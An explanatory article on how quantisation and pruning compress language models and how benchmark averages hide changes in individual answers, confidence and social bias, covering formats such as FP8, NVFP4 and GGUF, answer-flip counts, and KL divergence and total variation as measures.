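# How quantisation and pruning change large language models in ways benchmark scores miss

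## What do quantisation and pruning do to a language model?

Quantisation and pruning compress a trained language model, making it smaller and cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. Pruning removes some of the numbers, one at a time or in whole blocks. Engineers compare the compressed model with the full-precision original, which usually stores its numbers in a 16-bit format (BF16 or FP16). They mostly compare average benchmark scores, which often barely change. Researchers who examine individual answers, long documents, rare facts, longer stretches of writing and the model's confidence have found changes that the averages hide.

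The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 203 at 4 bits. Compression also saves energy, because the hardware has to read the weights from memory again at every step of generating text. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of 28 models and found that the 8-bit versions used about 27% less GPU energy on average.

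### From weights to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by large matrices, whose entries are called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every text. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations, and they depend on the text.

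Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which transform each token's vector on its own. Many recent large models replace the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", a set of parallel MLPs from which a small router picks a few for each token. Every layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector changes gradually from layer to layer.

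After the last layer, one more matrix W turns the final vector h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z = Wh. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution flatter or more peaked. To write text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows the effects of pruning through the same three stages: vectors, logits and probabilities. Quantisation also changes the weights, which shifts the vectors and, through them, the logits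 and next-token probabilities.

### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest form of quantisation is round-to-nearest. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, write it out for activations, and the same formula serves for weights:

w′ = s × clip(round(w / s), −q, q), with s = α × max|w| / q and q = 2^(b − 1) − 1

Here b is the number of bits and s is the step, the distance between neighbouring values on the grid. Dividing a weight by s and rounding gives a whole number, and "clip" limits that number to the range from −q to q. The compressed file stores the whole numbers and one copy of s. The clipping ratio α is 1 when the grid reaches just far enough to include the largest weight.

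For example, a model might have four weights of 0.31, −0.07, 0.02 and −0.70. With 4 bits, q is 7, so the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. The largest weight has size 0.70, so the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by the step and rounding gives the stored numbers 3, −1, 0 and −7. Multiplying these by the step gives weights of 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.7. The smallest weight becomes 0, 0.31 and −0.07 change slightly, and −0.70 stays the same.

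Adding a fifth weight of 7.0 increases the step to 1.0. The first three weights then round to zero and −0.70 becomes −1.0, so a single outlier has removed nearly all the group's detail. Setting α to 0.1 would return the step to 0.1 and restore the detail in the small weights, but the outlier would become 0.7, a tenth of its true size. Real models contain outliers, particularly among their activations, and much of the design of quantisation methods is aimed at limiting their effect.

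One remedy is to give each small group of weights its own step, or scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. The extra scales take up memory. If 16 weights of 4 bits each share an 8-bit scale, each weight takes up 4.5 bits on average.

### Number formats and quantisation methods

A number format fixes which values a weight can take, and a quantisation method determines which of those values each weight gets. Formats and methods are often mixed up in model names, and many combinations of the two are possible.

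FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. Its values lie close together near zero and further apart as they grow, so it represents a wide range of sizes better than an evenly spaced 8-bit grid. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights, describes a typical arrangement. Each 128-by-128 block of weights shares one scale, and the software rounds activations to 8 bits as the model runs.

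NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. Apart from the sign, each number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has a further 32-bit scale. MXFP4 uses one scale for every 32 numbers and restricts that scale to powers of two (*QATFactory*, 2026). It therefore takes less memory to store and less computation to decode, but approximates the original numbers less closely.

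NF4, a 4-bit format in the software library bitsandbytes, places most of its 16 values near zero to suit weights that follow a bell curve. Each block of 64 weights usually has its own scale. The method is quick to apply because it needs no sample text.

GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on laptops and desktop computers. One GGUF file can hold weights at several precisions. The label Q8_0 means 8-bit codes, and Q4_K_M means mostly 4-bit codes, with some sensitive matrices at higher precision. The Q4_K scheme groups 256 weights into eight sub-blocks of 32, each with its own scale and offset. It compresses those scales and offsets to 6 bits each, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

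GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to cancel as much of the error in the layer's output as possible. To measure that output, it needs calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model. AWQ also uses calibration data, to find the weights that multiply large activations. It enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks the matching activations by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged and reduces the relative rounding error where it would do the most harm.

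LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8-bit integers, except for the few activation dimensions that contain outliers, which it handles in a separate 16-bit calculation.

Even within one format, the choice of scale measurably affects the model's output. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several ways of converting Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, to NVFP4. Setting each scale from the largest weight in its block gave a mean KL divergence (a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's) of 0.0315. Choosing the scales to minimise the error in each layer's output reduced it to 0.0290.

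All these methods start from a finished model. In quantisation-aware training, developers round the weights during training. The model computes with the rounded values while the training software keeps and updates a higher-precision copy, so the weights reach values that still work well after rounding. In a large-scale example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers kept a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights and rounded it to MXFP4 throughout the later stages of training. A variant, quantisation-aware distillation, trains the rounded model to reproduce the full-precision model's output probabilities. Training takes far more computation than rounding a finished model, so people who compress somebody else's model rarely attempt it.

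A file's format label does not show which of these methods was used to make it. The models tested in *QUASAR* (2026) include GGUF files in the same 4-bit format, Q4_0, some made by plain rounding, some by calibrated choice of scales and some by quantisation-aware training.

### Formats in use in 2026

Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight checkpoints (downloadable sets of weights) released from July 2024 to August 2026. Of these, 50 store their weights in BF16, 27 in FP8 and nine wholly or partly in a 4-bit format. Many of the FP8 checkpoints are official versions of models also released in BF16. Developers increasingly release their largest models in compressed form, and several from MiniMax and Z.ai appear on the list only in FP8. The count excludes the GGUF format because Yang and Armour ran everything in vLLM, a program for serving models on GPUs.

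In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) pair formats with software as most users now do, with FP8 and NVFP4 in vLLM on servers and GGUF in llama.cpp on personal machines. They describe Q8_0 and Q4_K_M as the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that most local users run. The GGUF file for the 27-billion-weight model they tested is 54 gigabytes in BF16, 29 in Q8_0 and 17 in Q4_K_M.

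A model described as "4-bit" seldom has all its weights in 4 bits. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares several prominent releases and finds that they store the experts in 4 bits and other parts at higher precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses MXFP4 for its experts, Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit integers after quantisation-aware training, and DeepSeek's release uses FP4. The first two keep their attention layers, router and final output matrix at higher precision, and DeepSeek stores most of its other weights in FP8. NVIDIA's NVFP4 copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, quantised after training and meant for the serving program SGLang, likewise converts only the matrix multiplications inside the experts.

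The K2-Horizon developers report that experts hold 97% of their model's 375 billion weights, so quantising the experts alone achieves most of the possible memory saving. It shrinks the model from 706 gibibytes in BF16 to 364 in FP8 or 214 in NVFP4. When they extended FP8 to attention and the other dense layers, they saved only 6 more gibibytes, and the mean of three benchmarks fell by 0.88 points. The size of that drop is uncertain because the comparison used single runs, but five earlier checkpoints of the same model gave the same ordering on average.

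The K2-Horizon model's mean score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4), and by 0.07 points with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8). The developers released the W4A4 version anyway, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can multiply directly in 4 bits only when both the weights and the activations are 4-bit.

### Removing weights

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity. The oldest approach, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. It needs no data, but it ignores the inputs that the weights multiply.

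Wanda corrects for this with a score for each weight:

score(i, j) = |w(i, j)| × ‖x(j)‖

The second factor is the norm, or overall size, of the activations that reach input j over the calibration data. Suppose one weight is 0.31 and its input has norm 1, while another is 0.02 and its input has norm 50. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is smaller, but Wanda removes the first because its score is 0.31, compared with 1.0 for the second. Wanda compares scores within each row of the matrix and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

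After SparseGPT removes a weight, it adjusts the remaining weights in the row to keep the layer's output on the calibration data as close as possible to the original, much as GPTQ does after rounding. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, deleting a weight of 0.02 on one and adding 0.02 to the weight on the other leaves the output unchanged. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the adjustment makes up for only part of the change in output.

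Unstructured pruning can set any weight in the matrix to zero, but ordinary GPU code gains little speed from it because the hardware still multiplies by the zeros. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that requires two zeros in every run of four weights. NVIDIA GPUs have circuits that skip those zeros, but the method has to delete two weights from a group even when all four matter.

Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller model that runs faster without special hardware. SliceGPT, for example, first rotates the vectors that pass between layers so that the most important directions come first, without changing the model's output. It then deletes the least important directions, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

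Layer removal is a coarser form of pruning. A layer adds its result to the incoming vector, so if the vector points in almost the same direction before and after, the model can often work without that layer. Some methods remove whole blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, while others remove only one kind of layer. Dropping eight attention layers from Mistral-7B reduces it from 7.1 to 6.8 billion weights, while dropping eight MLP layers reduces it to 5.7 billion, according to He and colleagues.

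Engineers usually retrain a model after heavy magnitude pruning or after removing layers, because the damage is otherwise large. Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to work without retraining. SliceGPT can also be used without it, though engineers commonly fine-tune the model briefly afterwards. Whether a study includes retraining matters when comparing results, because retraining can greatly change how a pruned model behaves.

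### How researchers score a compressed model

Perplexity is the cheapest test. The model reads an existing text, and the software records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. In the 4-bit version of the 36-billion-weight K2-Horizon model for Apple computers, perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, rose 1.2%, from 11.368 to 11.508. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small GGUF models, recommends a single perplexity check to catch builds that do not work at all, but warns against using it in place of tests of particular abilities.

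Benchmarks test those abilities in two main ways. In multiple-choice scoring, the model reads a question with its options and writes nothing. The software counts the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities of the full option texts instead. In open generation, the model sees no options and writes its own answer, which the software checks against the correct one.

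A question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, shows how multiple-choice scoring differs from open generation. Natalia's clip sales come to 48 in April and drop by half in May, and the model has to find the total for the two months, which is 72. Suppose a multiple-choice version offers 60, 72, 96 and 120. If the full-precision model gives 72 a probability of 0.70 and the compressed model gives it 0.40, with no other option above 0.30, both models score a full point. In open generation, the compressed model has to write out that May's figure is 24, add it to 48 and state 72, which may take fifty tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong number early on can make later steps wrong too.

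By these measures, 8-bit models and good 4-bit models usually keep their average accuracy within a point or two of the original. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models on GSM8K and five multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average scores in per cent, with the lower result where the study ran 4-bit GPTQ in two software packages.

| Llama model | 16-bit | FP8 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
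|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 47.81 | 47.74 | 42.09 | 37.67 |
| 3 billion | 61.45 | 61.10 | 59.76 | 59.64 |
| 8 billion | 69.23 | 69.36 | 67.42 | 66.91 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.1) | 78.76 | 78.55 | 78.70 | 78.51 |
| 405 billion | 81.89 | 82.19 | 82.20 | 81.76 |

Newer models follow the same pattern. Across Yang and Armour's 28 pairs, FP8 scored a median of 0.15 points below BF16. The largest K2-Horizon model averaged 91.7% in BF16, 91.8% in FP8 and 91.2% in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit release of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, made with quantisation-aware distillation, kept a median of 99.52% of the original accuracy over 35 benchmarks.

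The rule has exceptions even when models are judged only by their average score. Small models lose more points at 4 bits. The 1-billion-weight Llama lost ten under GPTQ, and the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model lost 6.9 in Q4_K_M. Large models can also lose points. On a second, harder set of six benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found that the 405-billion-weight Llama lost five points under AWQ, nearly all because its score on one instruction-following test fell from 76 to 48. The same model lost twelve points at 8 bits under SmoothQuant, which evens out activation outliers before rounding. An average also doesn't show which questions a model answered correctly, so two models can have the same score while getting different questions right.

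## How can a compressed model keep its score while its answers change?

If compression turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, a model's benchmark score stays the same even though 60 results have changed. Researchers call each change an answer flip. Counting flips takes no extra computation, because scoring both models already produces the two lists of answers.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) made the first broad count of changed answers in compressed language models. They applied six quantisation schemes to five chat models (three Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights and two Yi models with 6 and 34 billion) and ran seven tasks, including MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They counted a flip only when an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong option to another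 would have raised their multiple-choice flip rates by 20 to 40%.

Accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in most cases, and within about two in nearly all the others. The table gives the MMLU results for the smallest and largest Llama models, which scored 47.2% and 63.2% at 16 bits. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and flips are a percentage of all questions.

| Scheme | 7B: accuracy change | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change | 70B: flips |
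|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| LLM.int8() | −0.30 | 4.15 | −0.55 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62 | −0.24 | 3.73 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 | 8.26 | −0.45 | 4.26 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 | 7.50 | −0.76 | 4.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65 | −0.78 | 5.65 |

The highest figure, 13.6%, comes from a model that also lost 2.4 points, so the change was partly visible in its score. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of the same model is a clearer case. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, its accuracy exactly matched the original's, yet 6.1% of the results had changed. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept nearly all the answers the same, with at most 1.4% flips on any of the seven tasks.

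Pruning had the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B one by one, MMLU flips rose almost linearly, starting well before accuracy fell. Flips also rose steadily as they removed more weights with Wanda, while accuracy barely changed. SliceGPT caused many flips even at low sparsity.

An earlier paper on image recognition, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker and colleagues, 2019), examined which images a classifier gets wrong after compression. Dutta and colleagues cite it among several papers that found compressed image classifiers were more biased even though their accuracy held.

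### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Rounding errors would understandably spoil some right answers, but it is harder to see why they would correct about as many wrong ones. On a four-option question, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only one right option among the remaining three. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones, so there are more answers to spoil than to correct.

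A small disturbance from compression can change a model's answer only when the margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices, is small. Models tend to have larger margins when they are right, so their wrong answers change more often. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. After 4-bit quantisation with bitsandbytes, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed.

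Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the original model gets 630 right and 370 wrong. At those rates, about 32 right answers change and become wrong, and about 49 wrong answers change. The accuracy and flip rates that Dutta and colleagues report for this model imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, which makes 24 or 25 here. The score therefore falls by 7 or 8 questions, from 63.0% to about 62.2%, while 81 answers have changed. If each of the 49 had moved to one of the other three options at random, only 16 would have become right and the score would have fallen by 16 questions. More become right because a model that picks the wrong answer often has the right one in second place.

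The same sum in symbols is:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × w × g − a × r

Here a is the original accuracy, r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that change, and g is the share of changed wrong answers that become right. If wrong answers changed at the same 5.0% rate as right ones, the model would gain about 9 correct answers and lose 32, and its score would drop by more than two points. Wrong answers change more often than that, which offsets most of the loss.

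The balance is not exact, however. Dutta and colleagues report fifteen 4-bit results on MMLU for the five chat models, and all of them are losses, from 0.14 to 2.07 points. Compression does some net damage, and the average score shows that part of the change.

In principle, two models with the same score could differ far more than this. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, define correctness agreement as the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both score 60%, the two sets of right answers must overlap on at least 20% of the questions and can overlap on at most 60%. The flip rate follows from the two accuracies and the agreement:

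flips = accuracy of the original + accuracy of the copy − 2 × agreement

So a pair of models at 60% could have anything from no flips to 80%.

Rababah and colleagues measured agreement, the share of questions that the original and its copy both got right, for GGUF copies of four models at 2 to 8 bits. The highest value was 68.2%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. They read this as a flip rate of 31.8%, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so the flip rate, counting only questions that exactly one of them got right, is about 15%.

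Even 15% may overstate the effect of quantisation. On ARC, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits, then hardly changed between 8 and 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B's rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. Rounding errors grow as the number of bits falls, so a large change at 8 bits followed by a plateau suggests that the original and quantised models were tested in different setups. The measure is sound, but these values probably include effects other than compression.

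### Margins and rounding noise

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turn the margin explanation into a formula. They studied reward models, which give each response a score so that other software can pick the better of two responses or train a language model to write better ones. The margin m here is the difference between the two scores. If quantisation adds random noise to m, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

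P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie has a 50% chance of flipping. A margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of two σ about 2%.

Shewale and colleagues tested this on 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and on further sets of maths solutions. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, 89 to 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula overestimated the number of flips in every case, usually by 20 to 45%. It was less accurate for ordinary chat models acting as judges. For one of them, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6% because some decisions with wide margins also changed.

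In one of the reward models, which has 1 billion weights, the changes cancelled out almost perfectly. Quantisation to NF4 changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, and its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%. Before quantisation, about 2,639 decisions were right and 346 were wrong, so roughly 2% of the right ones changed and 17% of the wrong ones. The model chooses between only two responses, so every wrong decision that changes becomes right, which helps the gains offset the losses.

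Smaller models make more decisions with margins small enough for noise to reverse. In the Qwen3 family of reward models, 24.9% of decisions had margins below two σ at 0.6 billion weights, compared with 7.0% at 8 billion. The share of decisions that flipped under NF4 fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. Dutta and colleagues also found fewer flips in larger models and on easier tasks. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes scheme, flips ranged from 5.7 to 10.9% on MMLU and from 3.8 to 6.7% on the easier PIQA.

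If the noise has no preferred direction, near ties should flip about half the time. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) offers a direct check in two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. When these models ran on school maths problems with 4-bit weights and activations, 47% of token choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped in one model and 51% in the other.

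Quantisation may also change the margins in a systematic way. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that it shrinks them roughly along a straight line:

m′ ≈ c × m + b

Here m′ is the margin after quantisation, and c is usually below one, which shrinks the margin. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the fitted line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. Shrinkage brings margins closer to zero, where the offset b or the remaining noise can push them across and flip the answer. It can't flip an answer on its own, since half of a positive margin is still positive.

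Not all models follow this pattern. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) applies the same line to a small model that reads a question and picks an option in a single pass. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so there was almost no shrinkage, but the offset went from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise around the line grew. The line still predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points. Shewale and colleagues found shrinking margins in reward models, but accounting for the shrinkage did not help them predict which decisions would flip. The evidence is stronger for the simpler finding that flips happen mainly where margins are small.

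A flip rate depends on the questions as well as the compression method. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4% of the questions resembling the model's own training tasks had a margin below one, compared with 59% of the questions from public datasets. The same rounding changed far more answers to the public-dataset questions.

### Why perplexity can stay the same

Gains and losses can also cancel in perplexity, because it is based on an average log-probability. Suppose a text has two tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. If compression doubles the first probability to 1/4 and halves the second to 1/16, the average log-probability does not change, and the perplexity is still 8.

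More generally, suppose compression adds an error e(t) to the log-probability of the correct token at position t. Over N tokens,

new perplexity = old perplexity × exp(−(1/N) × Σ e(t))

If the errors are symmetric around zero, their average over a long text is close to zero, even if individual errors are large. The exponential of that average is then close to 1, so the perplexity hardly changes.

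Dutta and colleagues plotted these errors for Llama-2-13B on WikiText-2 and found them roughly symmetric under four quantisation schemes. They then imitated compression by adding random noise to the chat version's log-probabilities. The third column gives the share of the text's tokens that the model would have chosen under greedy decoding.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | Tokens chosen correctly | KL divergence |
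|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 |

At the highest noise level, the model's first choice is correct about a third as often as before, but perplexity is unchanged.

Dutta and colleagues call this an analogy, and it exaggerates the effect. A real model's probabilities must add up to one. Noise tends to increase their sum, because doubling one probability adds more than halving an equal one takes away. For example, 0.5 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25. Dividing by the new sum lowers the probability of the correct token on average, so perplexity rises. With that correction, the first noise level in the table would raise perplexity by about a fifth. Real compressed models usually show a small rise, such as the 1.2% for the 4-bit K2-Horizon model. The rise is still a poor guide to how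 many individual predictions have changed, because much of the change in probabilities cancels out.

### From changed probabilities to changed tokens

Two measures avoid the cancellation by comparing the original and compressed models directly. Let p(v) be the probability that the original gives to token v at some position, and q(v) the probability that the compressed model gives it. Then

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

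total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Both sums run over the vocabulary, and researchers average the results over all positions in a text. Both measures are zero only when the two distributions are the same. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence has no upper limit and is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

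Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the compressed model gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. A probability of 0.08 has moved from the first token to the second, so the total variation is 0.08, and the KL divergence is about 0.014. The most probable token has also changed, which is called a token flip. If the original probabilities had been 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the same movement would have left the first token far ahead. So you can't tell from either measure alone whether the token flips at a single position, but over a long text both are closely related to the number of flips.

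For KL divergence the relation is roughly a square root, for the following reasons:

1. Compression shifts every logit by a small amount. Call the typical size of the shift ε.
2. The gap between the two leading tokens then changes by an amount proportional to ε.
3. A token flips if the shift closes the gap and is larger than it. When small gaps of different sizes are about equally common, doubling ε doubles the number of gaps within reach. The flip rate is therefore proportional to ε.
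4. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so its graph has a flat bottom at ε = 0. Near the bottom of such a curve, height grows with the square of the distance. KL divergence is therefore proportional to ε².
5. It follows that ε is proportional to the square root of KL divergence, and so is the flip rate.

If two tokens are equally probable, shifting the gap between their logits by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125 and a total variation of 0.025. Doubling the shift to 0.2 quadruples the KL divergence to about 0.0050 but only doubles the total variation, to about 0.050. The flip rate would also double.

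Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured these relations on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations were several kinds of quantisation and pruning, as well as removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and checked at each position whether their most probable next tokens differed.

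The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of the top tokens have changed, regardless of the compression method.

This near equality was observed in real models and is not mathematically required. Felicio proves that a token can flip only if total variation at that position is at least half the margin between the top two probabilities. This proof sets an upper limit on the flip rate, but a typical copy reached only 16% of it. In real text, two effects happen to offset each other. Near ties are more common than wider gaps, which adds flips, while tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but few flips.

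The square-root rule also held, but its constant varied about fourfold across pairings of model and text, mostly because KL divergence is an average over positions. For example, two texts can both have an average KL divergence of 0.04. If every position in the first text has 0.04, the square root is 0.2 everywhere. If a quarter of the positions in the second have 0.16 and the rest have zero, the square root is 0.4 at that quarter and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.1. The second text therefore has about half as many flips for the same reported KL divergence. School maths solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and most of the change occurs at a few tokens.

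The choice between KL divergence and total variation matters when someone compares figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. When the two copies were of different models and tested on different texts, this happened in 11% of cases with KL divergence and 1% with total variation. For copies of the same model on the same text, it happened in 0.2% of cases with KL divergence, which is therefore a safe way to choose between two conversions of one model.

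Because the number of token flips scales with the square root of KL divergence, cutting KL divergence to a quarter only halves the flips. When the Beam developers chose better scales for their NVFP4 conversion, they reduced KL divergence by 8%, which by this rule would reduce flips by about 4%. Felicio found the same pattern in a family of models made with quantisation-aware training. Compared with ordinary quantisation, these models had 29 to 57% of the KL divergence but 55 to 77% of the flip rate.

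Felicio registered predictions before testing them on new material. On computer code, total variation still matched the flip rate in all eight models from the original set, though the ratio dropped to about 0.91 for one newer model. The square-root rule begins to understate flips above about 0.25 nats and fails completely at 2 bits per weight, where almost every token changes. The rule explains why Dutta and colleagues had already found that KL divergence and answer flips rank compressed models in nearly the same order on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

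### Hidden changes in decisions and social bias

In a 2026 study, Blagojevich and Sunderland tested models on practical tasks that involve picking one option from a fixed list, such as identifying which of 77 requests a bank customer is making or deciding whether a software agent should use a tool. They put 31,275 public questions to a model with 27 billion weights and to its 4-bit Q4_K_M copy. The copy got six fewer questions right, a drop of 0.02 percentage points, but 1,000 of its answers differed from the original's: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. The copy also ran in different software from the original, a change that flips 156 answers even without quantisation.

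The margin explanation fits these numbers well. The original answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, so about 1.7% of its right answers and 11% of its wrong ones changed. Three quarters of the wrong answers that changed became right. Most of the changes also came from questions on which the original was unsure. Those where its top probability was below 0.7 made up 18% of the test but 89% of the flips. The copy changed four of the original's answers on the 19,233 questions where the original was at least 90% confident.

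Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in social bias. They made 50 quantised copies of ten chat models and compared them with the originals on 13 datasets, some where the model chooses between given answers and others where it writes freely. They labelled responses as biased or unbiased and checked whether each dataset's overall bias score had changed by more than chance would explain.

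In one dataset of conversations with several turns, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score showed no significant change. In two multiple-choice datasets, 13 to 14% did. The 21% is less certain because another language model, Llama Guard 3, was used to classify the written responses as biased or unbiased. When Hua and colleagues checked its classifications, they found that it overcounted changes on two of the other datasets with written answers.

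On multiple-choice questions, uncertain responses were again more likely to change. Those with high uncertainty changed 10 to 20% of the time, while those with low uncertainty changed less than 2% of the time on most datasets. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantising it, more of its responses changed. This supports the idea that uncertainty causes the flips, although the training may also have altered other things in the model.

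Changes in bias can also cancel out when bias falls for one group of people and rises for another. Hua and colleagues measured bias on BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions about people from different social groups. Averaged over all models, the share of biased responses fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men. In the quantised copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The largest changes in individual copies were a 14.1% fall for short people in one and an 18.6% rise for men in another.

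Hua and colleagues found that larger models were no safer, which seems to contradict the results on reward models and on MMLU. But they compared how often a model's overall bias scores changed significantly, whereas the other two studies counted individual answers.

### When unchanged accuracy is enough

For some uses, it doesn't matter which questions a compressed model gets right, as long as it is right as often as the original. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be sufficient when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. If someone uses a model to sort a million support messages into folders, and every mistake does the same small harm, replacing one set of mistakes with another of the same size makes no difference. Many flips also replace one guess with another, since they happen where the original model gave its top answers almost equal probabilities.

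A flip can also leave the final answer unchanged. Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. Across six combinations of model and quantisation method, quantisation changed the chosen solution in 15 to 66% of problems but the final answer in only 3 to 10%, because different solutions often led to the same answer. In a separate test with 16 solutions per problem, they found no statistically clear harm from quantisation.

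The argument is weaker when someone tries to exploit the near ties. Shewale and colleagues also built 1,260 problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. Simple 4-bit rounding made the reward models with fewer than 8 billion weights easier to fool, with 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. The effect depended on the method and reversed with NF4 on a second family of reward models.

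Accuracy is also not enough when a system needs the same output as before. Software tests that compare a new version's answers with stored ones will fail on every flip, whether the new answer is better or worse. Speculative decoding is faster when two models' outputs match. A small draft model proposes several tokens, the large model accepts or rejects them, and each rejection adds time. Felicio found that total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens under greedy decoding with an average error of 1.1 to 2.4%.

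A stable average doesn't help a bank customer whose request went to the right department last week and goes to the wrong one this week, even if another customer's request is now handled correctly. The same is true of groups, as the bias results show. When the real task differs from the benchmark, a high flip rate is also a sign that other behaviour may have changed. Dutta and colleagues found, for instance, that among their larger models, those with more MMLU flips tended to get lower marks for written conversation.

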